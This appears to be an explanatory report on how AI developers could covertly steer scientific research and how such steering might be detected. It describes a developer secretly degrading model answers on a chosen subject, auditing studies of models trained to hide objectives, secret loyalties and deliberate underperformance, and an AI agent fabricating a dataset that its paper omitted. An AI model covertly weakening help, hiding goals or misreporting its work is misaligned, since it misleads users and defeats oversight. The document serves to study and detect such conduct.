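AI companies could steer research on their own products, and they have more ways to do it than tobacco or sugar companies had. But nobody has documented a developer covertly steering scientists away from a topic through its AI assistant. The closest known case was in June 2026, when Anthropic secretly weakened its model's help with building advanced language models. The company had mentioned this in a long technical document, and it dropped the secrecy within about two days.

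Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether chatbots make lonely teenagers lonelier. A single company may make the chatbot, help fund the project, hold the conversation records that could answer the question, and supply the AI assistant that finds the literature and writes the analysis code. Cigarette companies also funded studies of smoking, but scientists could buy cigarettes in any shop and count deaths without the companies' help.

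### Six ways to influence research

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the study of technology to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. It describes six ways technology companies can influence research, none of which usually involves fraud. Most of its examples come from social media.

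A company can suppress its internal research. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its apps and virtual-reality headsets. They said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using the headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. The alleged legal advice is more worrying than the alleged deletions, because if research is never done, there are no findings for employees to leak.

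Selective publishing is harder to prove. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. The bans came during a surge in hate speech, which might have subsided anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, although some have presumably failed.

Biased design means choosing methods that make a convenient result more likely. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers set the threshold for statistical significance at 10%. Studies of possible harms around the 2020 US election, which Meta ran with academics, used the usual 5% and corrected for testing many outcomes. One of them found 2.6% fewer votes for Trump among people who left the platform. The adjusted p-value was 7.6%, so the result missed the 5% threshold but would have passed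 the 10% one. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and the teams were different, so the contrast doesn't show that anybody picked a threshold to protect Meta.

In selective funding, a company supports research that suits it. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or facilitated research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing misinformation. Nudges may well help, but research on them focuses on users' behaviour as the problem rather than the platform's design, so it is a candidate for industrial distraction. An AI company could similarly fund studies of how people misuse chatbots but no studies of how the company designs them.

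Companies can also hinder independent research. X ended affordable access to its data for academics and told some researchers to delete what they had already collected or pay $42,000 a month.

The last mechanism, performative collaboration, means working with academics mainly for the company's practical purposes. Meta is giving four selected laboratories data on teenage users through the non-profit Center for Open Science. The laboratories may not ask for the specific content that the teenagers saw or shared. Yet Meta's own research had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The laboratories therefore can't test the explanation that Meta's evidence suggests. Privacy is a good reason to withhold such content, though, and calling the project "performative" assumes a motive that its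 terms don't establish.

The paper's closest AI example is Timnit Gebru, who left Google after refusing to retract work on the problems of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say Google fired her. AI developers now hold conversation records at least as revealing as social media data, so they have similar opportunities to steer research and an even stronger privacy argument for refusing access.

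### How many ties go undisclosed?

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and two collaborators examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties between researchers and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. All four companies develop AI or belong to groups that do. They counted funding, employment or joint work with company staff if the tie was recent enough that the journals' rules required disclosure.

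| What the team examined | Share with a tie |
|---|---|
| All papers, judging only by what each paper disclosed | 20% |
| All papers, after a search of public records on the authors | 49% |
| Papers whose authors declared no competing interests | 42% |
| Academic editors | 34% |
| Reviewers who had agreed to be named | 30% |
| All papers, counting authors, editors and reviewers (estimate) | 80% |

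No published paper disclosed an editor's or reviewer's tie to a company. Support was concentrated among a minority of authors. About 21% of the 1,210 authors had any tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. Nearly every author with six or more papers in the sample had a tie.

The 80% figure measures contact more than influence. A paper counts if an author, the editor or a reviewer has a link to any of the four companies, and co-writing a paper with an employee counts as a link. The figure is also based on the assumption that anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones. However, the search missed a lot. When the team compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

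The ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm by the platforms. The misinformation group had nearly twice as many papers, but each received about half as many citations. The team could not tell whether companies had redirected researchers or picked ones already working on the topic.

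Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, came closer to separating redirection from selection by studying 3,965 AI researchers who held positions at both a university and a company, and comparing the papers they wrote with each team. Their company papers were more likely to be about subjects such as engineering and language processing, and less likely to be about problems from medicine, biochemistry or physics. So companies do redirect researchers as well as select them. This is hardly covert, since people expect an employer to influence the work it pays for. The company papers also received 12% to 44% more citations, which Yue attributes to company resources such as computing power and data.

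Scientists may find resources from AI companies hard to refuse. Varma (2026) points out in an opinion piece, *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research*, that US federal funding of research and development fell from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2022.

### Weaker help on chosen subjects

Social media companies mostly control money and data, but an AI developer also controls how much help scientists get with their daily work. Anthropic used this power both openly and covertly in Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026.

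The covert limit appeared on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, which describes its capabilities and safety tests. If a request seemed to concern developing frontier language models (the most advanced ones), Anthropic's software would make Claude's answer less useful. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer and never know. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's list of methods, which included altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered, and fine-tuning a small part of the model.

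Anthropic said it set the limit because recent models can speed up their own development, and it wanted to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate" its terms of service. AI researchers were furious. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports critics' fears that the policy would hamper academic research.

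Anthropic apologised and began visibly sending such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower, with fewer false alarms, and allowed a quicker launch (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). This engineering reason is believable, but it would justify hiding almost any restriction.

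Anthropic had estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An average over all users is a poor measure of how a restriction aimed at one subject affects the people working on it. If those organisations had produced 0.1% of traffic, the limit would have affected about 30% of their requests. They probably produced more than that, which would lower the percentage.

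By the tests set out at the start of this report, the case is mixed. Anthropic published the policy but hid each use of it. It gave a safety reason, but also stood to gain from slowing its competitors. Users who did not know the limit had been applied could not appeal it. However, the limit did not target research on harm from Anthropic's products, and nobody has shown that it changed what any scientist studied. The case is good evidence that a leading developer can secretly give less help on some subjects than on others, and that at least one was willing to do so.

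The limits that Anthropic disclosed to users covered biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and were meant to stop people from building biological weapons or attacking computers. Claude notified users when it passed their request to the weaker model. In Anthropic's tests, Fable handled 95% of cases without passing them on, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the company's restrictions would obstruct people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

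Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that biomedical researchers can now apply for a version with fewer restrictions through a verification programme. This lets them contest the limit, but it leaves a company to decide whose research deserves the better tool. Scientists who don't want to apply may drift towards subjects where the assistant is more helpful, even if Anthropic doesn't intend this.

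### Contract terms

Developers can also restrict research by contract. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes a passage from the Fable system card noting that using Claude to develop competing models violates Anthropic's terms of service. Such a rule protects an ordinary business interest, but a university group that trains its own language model, perhaps to study how models acquire biases, may be unsure whether its model competes with Claude. A cautious university lawyer could advise against the project without anyone at Anthropic knowing about it.

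A condition on data access can bias results even if it doesn't mention any topic. Social media companies typically require researchers who use their data to delete any content the companies have removed. This protects privacy, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that it also removes extreme posts from the data, so researchers will underestimate how much harmful content there was. If an AI company shared conversation records on the same condition, studies of its chatbot could have the same problem.

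### Who can read a scientist's unpublished ideas?

Scientists tell AI assistants about hypotheses and results long before they publish them. In February 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* described plans to build AI into researchers' daily work. A developer that supplies such a tool may be able to see where a field is heading before its own members can.

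An AI company's own rules determine how much of its users' conversations it may look at. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) says the company may use consumer chats to improve Claude if the user agrees. It may also analyse conversations it has flagged for safety review, and use them to train the models that enforce its rules. Biologists and chemists are probably more likely than historians to have their conversations flagged.

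Business customers have more protection, but the rules have changed repeatedly. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, from June 2026 the company kept prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days, even for organisations that had arranged for it to keep nothing. In September Anthropic announced a system that would store this data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. By late November enterprise customers could keep the data on their own servers, Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

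A dispute that autumn showed why scientists might care. Anthropic had set up its own biology laboratory, and in September it published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). About 950 Claude agents had searched a huge DNA database and found an enzyme system that resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. Nobody yet knew what the new system did. The company said the agents had worked with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

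Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. But *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times.

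Nobody in the dispute alleged steering, and coincidence is quite possible, since scientists often make the same discovery independently. But outsiders can't check either assurance. To test the first, they would need to know what kind of account the Copenhagen team had, which settings it had chosen and what went into the model. To test the second, they would need Anthropic's internal access records.

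A developer with a biology laboratory competes with some of the biologists who use its assistant. If it read their conversations, it could try to publish first, and it could choose much more precisely whom to help. Early results and half-finished plans might give it a good idea of which scientists' methods would favour its product. Critics of the industrial selection model objected that no sponsor could know this in advance.

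Scientists can protect themselves by telling the assistant less, but then they lose some of its help. Nvidia and Palantir have already made that choice by restricting their use of advanced models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*.

### What might restrain a developer?

Competition is probably the strongest restraint on a developer acting alone. A chemist who gets poor answers from one assistant can try another, and a rival company has reason to publicise the difference. Competition is a weaker restraint when the whole industry has the same interest. Every developer might benefit from less research on whether chatbots harm their users, just as competing cigarette companies all benefited from doubt about lung cancer and jointly paid to spread it. Switching also becomes harder once an institute has built one company's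 model into its daily work.

Concern for reputation can also restrain companies. Anthropic dropped its hidden limit on Fable almost at once, and earlier in 2026 it had faced many complaints after quietly changing its coding tool in ways that developers said made it worse. But programmers can see when code fails, while scientists have no similar test for a topic the AI never raised. Critics knew about the hidden limit because Anthropic had written it down.

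Some employees would have to know about deliberate steering, and one of them might talk. The Meta documents reached Congress because staff handed them over. But leaks can be slow, and the documents show that some staff had worried about children using the headsets since 2017. Non-disclosure agreements discourage leaks, and adding a single line to a system prompt would require far fewer people to cooperate than Meta's research programme did. Some laboratories now let in outside assessors, who might notice such a line if their remit covered it.

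Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer a more technical protection. When scientists run a model on their own computers, its developer cannot read their prompts, add hidden instructions or change the model. The developer could still have trained a preference into the weights. Many laboratories also lack the equipment or staff to run a large model, so they would depend on another company, which could add its own instructions.

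Finally, a developer may have good reasons to limit help on some subjects. Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's limit on help with building frontier models legitimate, even if the motive was partly competitive, and called only the secrecy a serious mistake. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the limit itself, because Anthropic's staff could still use the model for work the company restricted for everyone else. A company can fairly decline to help its rivals, but a safety argument is less convincing when the company exempts itself from the limit.

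Safety limits are hardest to judge when they block research on harms the product itself might cause. To find out whether an assistant helps people make biological weapons, a scientist has to ask it about biological weapons. The developer has a strong reason to make the assistant refuse, but would also benefit if nobody outside the company could do the research. A verification programme could give such scientists access, but the developer would then be choosing who studies its product's dangers.

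## How could hidden steering by AI be detected?

Outsiders could detect hidden steering by obtaining documents or witnesses, testing the AI system, looking inside the model, or tracking which topics a field studies. Testing is the quickest, since an auditor who already suspects bias against a particular topic could find a moderate one within days. But a test can't show that anyone intended the bias, so investigators still need documents or a witness to establish intent.

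### Documents and people

The AI cases known so far came to light through documents, much as the tobacco and sugar campaigns did. A lawsuit forced the US government to produce records of what Justin Fox had asked ChatGPT about humanities grants. The news outlet NOTUS obtained internal guidance on the NIH's text analysis tool, and a watchdog group obtained Tony Cox's emails. Anthropic's hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 was the easiest to find, because the company had described it in a public document. None of these discoveries seems to have started with a user noticing something odd in an AI's answers.

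Covert steering through an AI assistant would leave records too:

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and its earlier versions | An instruction to play down a topic | The operator |
| Training data, and guidance for people who rate answers | Examples that teach a model to neglect a topic | The developer and its contractors |
| Search-ranking rules | Papers pushed down the results | The operator or its search supplier |
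| Conversation logs | What the assistant told each scientist | The developer, the customer or both |
| Tests of different model versions | Whether staff knew which version neglected the topic | The developer |
| Staff messages | Why somebody did it | The developer or operator |

A court can order a company to hand over any of these, but only after someone brings a case. Legislatures and some regulators can demand them too. Freedom-of-information laws mostly cover public bodies, so a journalist could ask a state university for the instructions it gave its own AI assistant, or a public funder for the prompts it used to sort proposals. But public bodies can often withhold a supplier's trade secrets.

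The humanities scholars could sue because they had received termination notices. A scientist whose assistant never mentions a topic gets no notice and would struggle to convince a court that there was anything to look for. Some records may also have been deleted by the time anybody becomes suspicious. Anthropic's 30-day record of conversations with its strongest models, for example, would no longer exist, whereas tobacco companies still had incriminating memos after forty years. Companies usually have to preserve relevant records once they expect a lawsuit, but they have no reason to expect one over steering that nobody has noticed.

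Developers can choose to share some of their logs. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a team that studies how people use Claude, publishes its findings and supports outside researchers, including by releasing a dataset. Such sharing is useful for studying drift, but much less useful for catching a dishonest developer, who could leave out the conversations that would reveal the steering.

AI could also reduce the number of people who know about a campaign. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of exposing it each year, independently of the others. If 100 people know, there is a 63% chance that somebody exposes it in the first year. If three people know, the chance is 3% in the first year and 26% over ten years.

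A smaller group probably does mean fewer leaks, but this calculation exaggerates the difference. Engineers outside the plan may come across a change to the system prompt, and users sometimes trick an assistant into revealing its instructions. A small group can also leave good evidence. Only two men drew up the lists of humanities grants to cancel, but one of them had ChatGPT do much of the sorting, so the judge could read the exact question and the answers. An official who rejected the same grants on instinct would have left much less evidence.

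### Testing the system

In a paired-prompt audit, an auditor sends a system requests that differ in only one respect and compares the answers statistically. An auditor who suspects that an assistant plays down a chemical's harms could ask for lists of toxicology research questions, sending half the requests to the assistant and the other half, in the same words, to the underlying model without the operator's hidden instructions. If the chemical appears in 20% of the model's lists and 15% of the assistant's, the auditor has to work out whether chance could explain the gap.

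*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports a similar test on "AI scientists", programs that take a research project from an idea to a finished paper. In each run, a program called The AI Scientist v2 was asked to choose four of 20 datasets on which to test a method. It ran 1,000 times with the best previous score on each dataset in the prompt and 1,000 times without. About a third of the runs in each version named their datasets. With the scores, 47% of the choices fell on the easiest fifth of the datasets, compared with 18% without them, which is about what chance would produce. Nobody was trying to steer the program, but the result shows that one detail in a prompt can greatly change an AI's research choices, and that an auditor can measure the change.

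The same study shows how an audit could go wrong. Another program, Agent Laboratory, picked one of the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, and in 80% when the scores were missing. The researchers shuffled the list in every run and replaced the datasets' names with random letters. If they had kept the same order, they might have mistaken this habit for a preference for particular datasets.

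### How many prompts does an audit need?

The number depends mainly on the size of the bias. Auditors commonly test at the 5% significance level and want an 80% chance of detecting a bias that does exist (80% power). If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts needed for each version is roughly:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the two thresholds and would be larger if the auditor wanted fewer mistakes. For rates of 20% and 15%, the part in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.1275 = 0.2875. Dividing by 0.05² (0.0025) gives 115, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 900.

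| Normal rate | Rate with steering | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 20% | 15% | about 900 |
| 20% | 19% | about 24,600 |
| 10% | 6% | about 720 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |

Even the largest of these audits is affordable. At an assumed one cent per answer, both versions together would cost about $490, plus the cost of classifying the answers. By contrast, the trial on scientists outlined earlier would need hundreds of people for a year or more.

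An operator could avoid detection by keeping the bias small, but a small bias achieves less. Cutting a topic from 20% of lists to 19% removes one mention in 20. That loss might still matter if its effect accumulated over many years in a large field, as in the models of industrial selection.

Auditing a system is harder when the auditor doesn't know which topic to suspect. Suppose each list contains 20 questions and the auditor checks it for 100 topics, so the average topic appears in 20% of lists. At 5% significance, about five topics would look suppressed or favoured by chance alone. Dividing the 5% among the 100 topics avoids most of these false alarms, but raises the number of prompts needed per version from 900 to about 2,150. The auditor could instead run the smaller test, then repeat it with new prompts for any topic that looked suspicious.

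All these figures treat the answers as independent. Sending one question 900 times measures the system's response to that wording very precisely, but gives little evidence of how it would answer a scientist who put the question differently. A good audit therefore uses many wordings and sends each one to both versions.

### Choosing what to compare

Every baseline available for comparison with the suspect answers has a weakness. The best baseline would be the same assistant without the suspect instruction, but usually only the operator can provide that. Comparing the assistant with its underlying model can reveal what the operator added, but not a preference that the developer trained into both. This comparison could also wrongly suggest steering, because a harmless instruction to keep answers short could reduce mentions of a rare topic.

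Comparing the assistant with a rival company's assistant can miss a bias that both share. For example, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic favour largely the same papers when they choose citations. Comparing the assistant with an older version of itself can reveal a change, but not a bias that was there from the start.

The auditor can also compare topics. One version of a prompt might ask about the harms of one company's product, and the other about a competitor's similar product. The evidence on two real products is never identical, so the assistant might have good reasons to answer differently. The auditor can avoid this problem by inventing both products, but a hidden preference for a real company might not affect answers about an imaginary one.

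Personalised answers complicate the comparison further. An assistant may adapt to a user's past conversations, employer or location, and an operator could apply an instruction only to toxicologists at certain universities. An auditor using new accounts would miss this. Auditors could instead recruit real scientists to send the test prompts from their own accounts. But each scientist might send only 20 prompts before getting bored, so detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 45 volunteers for each version, and more if the answers they received differed systematically from one scientist to another.

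Operators can also change an assistant without telling anyone. If an auditor tests one version in March and the other in April, an update in between could create a difference or hide one. Alternating between the versions solves most of this problem, and repeating a fixed set of prompts every week would show roughly when behaviour changed. An operator might still notice thousands of similar requests and turn off the steering instruction for those accounts.

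No published audit appears to have found an operator covertly steering scientists, and few if any seem to have tested for it. Even if an audit clearly showed that an AI was steering scientists, its operator could blame unintended drift.

### Looking inside the model

If a preference is in the model's weights, auditors have no written instruction to read. Researchers test whether auditors can still detect such preferences by planting hidden behaviours in models and having other people search for them. In one such test in 2025, three of four human teams found the hidden objective.

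In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried this on a larger scale. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to disclose it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was scepticism about AI regulation when specific laws came up. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

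Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI to write many varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, which sometimes exposed things the model would not say in conversation. On the models that were hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22% across all the tools. The scoring was generous in that an attempt counted as a success if one of ten guesses was correct, while a real auditor would have to investigate all ten. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might do better.

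The investigator easily found behaviours that showed up in ordinary answers, such as self-promotion. Like the scepticism about regulation, a bias against one research topic would show only when the subject came up. In one model with that scepticism, the investigator found it in just one of 16 attempts using conversation alone, but in 15 using the best tools.

Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. Talking with the models rarely exposed this. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models, because they kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. A similar method might reveal whom a steered assistant was trained to target.

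Deliberately weaker help may be especially hard to detect from outside. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 exercise in which outside testing was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside testing detected a planted loyalty only when auditors knew whom the model served, and rarely even then. Screening the training data worked better.

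Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn these into readable text. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions have to carry some of the information in the activation.

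Anthropic tried the method on a model with a planted motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An AI auditor that could read the descriptions identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without them, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Earlier tools had done well in this exercise by leading the auditor back to the training data. Outsiders seldom have that data, and the new method did not need it. But the auditor still missed the motive at least 85% of the time, so its failure to find one can't establish that a model has none.

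The method has also helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as someone whose first language was not English. This led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. If a model has an unintended bias toward suggesting certain topics, the cause might be similar, and an investigator might trace it in the same way.

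The descriptions sometimes include false details, so Anthropic looks for themes in them and checks important findings by other methods. Producing them for every word of a long conversation would also take too much computation. More generally, models can sometimes recognise tests, so behaving well in an audit doesn't prove that they behave well elsewhere.

Developers now put less emphasis on fully explaining how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has turned towards safety work that could help within 18 months. One reason is concern that models' answers and written reasoning will reveal less as more of the reasoning happens internally. Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from full reverse-engineering by December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

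Looking inside the model would miss steering that happens elsewhere, such as in a search engine's ranking rules. It might also find nothing if a company had chosen to release a version of the model that happened to neglect an inconvenient topic. Anyone can examine an open-weight model, but outsiders need the developer's permission to examine most of the leading models.

### Watching the field

Investigators can also start from the research and look for topics that shrink without a scientific reason. Topics often shrink for good reasons. Scientists may have answered the main question or found a better method, or a funder may have openly changed its priorities. A careful search for the other cases would go roughly as follows:

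1. Define the topic by the questions that papers ask, not by the words they use.
2. Pick comparison topics that had similar trends beforehand and were equally obscure and short of data.
3. Ask specialists whether there is a scientific reason for each decline, without telling them which topic is the suspect.
4. Compare scientists who use the suspected assistant with similar scientists who don't.
5. Check whether the decline started soon after a change to the assistant, and whether it appeared in proposals before it appeared in papers.

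Suppose a topic falls from 200 papers a year to 140, a drop of 30%, while similar topics fall by 10% on average. The 20-point difference could be due to chance. If the changes in ordinary topics follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 9% of them will fall at least that far below average. An investigator watching 500 topics would find about 46 such declines even with no steering. The fourth and fifth steps are therefore the most informative, although they require data on who uses which assistant and on rejected proposals, which funders keep confidential.

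It also helps to know who paid for the research. DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research*, tested a tool called InfluenceMapper on 2,046 studies of whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer, all of them included in reviews by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). The tool reads each paper's funding statements, declarations of interest and acknowledgements, lists every organisation named there, and classifies each one's relationship to the study and to each author.

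When the tool reported that an industry body had funded a study, it was right at least 98% of the time. When it reported that an author had received an industry grant, it was right only 54% to 83% of the time, depending on the substance. DeBono and colleagues did not measure how many ties the tool missed, so these figures cover only the accuracy of the ties it reported. People also had to decide which organisations were industry bodies, because names such as "Benzene Health Research Consortium" do not make this clear. They could not settle the status of nearly 1,500 of the organisations.

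Between 4% and 8% of the studies disclosed industry funding. The tool could find only ties that a paper disclosed, and in 52 studies an author worked for an industry body but declared no relationships. In the social media research described earlier, public records revealed many undisclosed ties, so the true share is probably higher here too.

Tracking studies' industry ties over time can suggest where a company may be trying to influence a debate. DeBono and colleagues found that a notable number of the aspartame studies with industry ties appeared after 2019, when advisers to IARC named the sweetener a high priority for review. They see this as a possible sign of commercial interest. But the announcement could also have encouraged independent scientists to study aspartame, and the published chart can't show whether it did because it counts only studies with industry ties.

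A tool like this could help expose industrial distraction or selection paid for with grants. It would miss steering through an AI assistant, because the assistant's operator doesn't have to pay the scientists, and scientists can't disclose an instruction to the assistant that they don't know about.

### Checking logs and code

When an AI system does much of the research, its logs may show choices that the finished paper leaves out. In one run that Luo and colleagues examined, Agent Laboratory made up a dataset instead of using the one provided. The log included the reason, which was to speed up the work, but the paper did not mention it.

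The researchers then measured how much such records help. For each of four kinds of flaw, they assembled 200 AI-run projects, half of which had the flaw. One kind was testing several methods and reporting only those with the best results. An AI auditor that read only the finished papers was right 51% of the time, about the same as random guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, catching 78% of the flawed projects but wrongly flagging 30% of the sound ones.

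That false-alarm rate would be a problem in practice, where flaws are probably less common. If 50 of 1,000 projects had a certain flaw, the auditor would catch about 39 and wrongly flag 285 others, so only about one flag in eight would be right. A person would need to check every flag. The researchers also created some of the flaws by hand, and real ones may be harder to spot.

Nobody planted a hidden instruction in these projects, so the result is only indirect evidence about steering, but it suggests that logs are worth checking. If an AI system considered ten hypotheses and dropped one without testing it, the paper would probably omit that one, but the log might list all ten. An investigator who compared many logs could see if the dropped hypothesis always concerned the same company's product. The logs would show the cause only if they included the system prompt, which an operator with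 something to hide could leave out. Logs also can't show a hypothesis that the system never wrote down.

### How soon would each route work?

The times below are rough judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has yet tried most of these routes on a real case of steering by AI.

| Kind of steering | Most promising route | Likely time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction that clearly reduces mentions of a topic | Paired-prompt audit | Days, once somebody suspects the topic |
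| An instruction aimed at a few users or used only briefly | A leak or staff messages | Years, if ever |
| A preference trained into the model | Paired-prompt audit, or screening of the training data | Days to months, if auditors know what to look for |
| Releasing the model version that neglects a topic | Paired-prompt audit for the bias, company records for the decision | Days for the bias, perhaps years for the decision |
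| Secret screening of grant proposals | Leaks, lawsuits or freedom-of-information requests | Months to years |
| Sponsored research that distracts from a harm | Search of disclosures and funding records | Soon after publication, if the ties are on record |

Watching the field is too slow to be the best way to detect any of these. A study might take three years to go from idea to published paper, and investigators would need several more years of papers to distinguish a decline in a topic from ordinary variation. But it doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular topic beforehand, so auditors could use it to decide where to start. They could then test the assistants that scientists in that field use. A clear bias against the shrinking topic might give a court or regulator enough reason to demand documents that could prove intent, which the bias alone would not.

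## Which institutional defences would still work?

Most defences against industry campaigns would still help against steering by AI, but few would work unchanged. They depend on scientists knowing who pays them, or on outsiders eventually reading a company's documents. Somebody who steers research through an AI assistant may avoid both. The most useful change would be to put duties on the companies that run the assistants, because scientists can't declare or contest an instruction they don't know about. Nobody has tried any of these defences on a real case of covert steering by AI, so these are judgements based on how each one performed against companies.

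### Disclosure

Journals ask authors to name their funders so that readers can take the money into account. These disclosures have let researchers measure the funding effect by comparing sponsored studies with others. They did less to stop campaigns, partly because many authors did not report their ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than a thousand people on Meta's research blog who had received funding or fellowships from the company, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its money. The first figure counts people and the second counts papers, so the gap is only a rough sign of missing disclosures. Some authors named a company as their funder but declared no competing interests.

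Bak-Coleman and colleagues blame undisclosed conflicts of interest on lax norms more than deceit. They want journals to ask authors, reviewers and editors about conflicts several times during publication, keep the answers in a shared database, and retract papers whose authors hid a conflict. Better disclosure might not be enough, though. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)* warns that declaring a conflict does not remove the bias and can make readers trust a study too much.

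Disclosure works only if the author knows about the tie. A scientist can declare that an assistant searched the literature, which would help investigators later compare users of different assistants. But only the operator can declare what was in the system prompt. Operators could easily publish the prompt, its earlier versions with dates, the names of any sponsors and the rules for ranking papers.

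Publishing the full prompt may help people get around safety rules, so an operator might reasonably show the text to auditors and publish only a list of the subjects the prompt restricts. An operator could also train the preference into the model and publish a prompt that doesn't mention it. Since a "Sponsored" label barely changed which books people chose, these declarations would probably help auditors more than the scientists using the assistant.

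### Public money

*The Perils of Industry Funded Research* (Bero, 2019) reports that industry paid for two-thirds of medical research worldwide by 2011. Public money lets scientists study questions that no company would pay for, but there is often too little of it. Meta reported spending $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. US federal grants for research on misinformation and disinformation totalled $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration, or about $67 million a year. Most of Meta's research and development budget goes on building products, but the company could match a year of those grants by spending about 0.15% of that budget on studying the products' effects.

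Public funding works as a defence only if the funder makes its decisions independently. The sugar industry got its own wording into a public research programme, and in the model of industrial selection, a public agency that rewarded merit made the bias worse. AI adds another weakness, because scientists with independent grants may all ask the same assistant what to read, and their funders may all use the same software to sort proposals.

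Funders could address part of this problem by paying for tools as well as people. A public computing centre could run open-weight models for universities that lack the equipment, and publish the instructions it gives them. Funders could also buy different screening products from one another, or set aside some money for proposals that a screen rejected but human experts liked. Governments steer research too, as the cancelled humanities grants show, so several funders that disagree offer better protection than one large public funder.

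### Contracts

Sponsors have often controlled research through contracts. In the 1980s a drug company paid a researcher to compare its thyroid drug with cheaper generic versions. She found that the generics were just as good, and the company fought hard to stop publication, including by taking legal action against her and her university. Tobacco companies responded to a 1981 Japanese study of passive smoking by paying academics for a rival study. The companies framed the rival study's questions, designed it, supplied the data and wrote the paper, then hid the extent of their role for decades.

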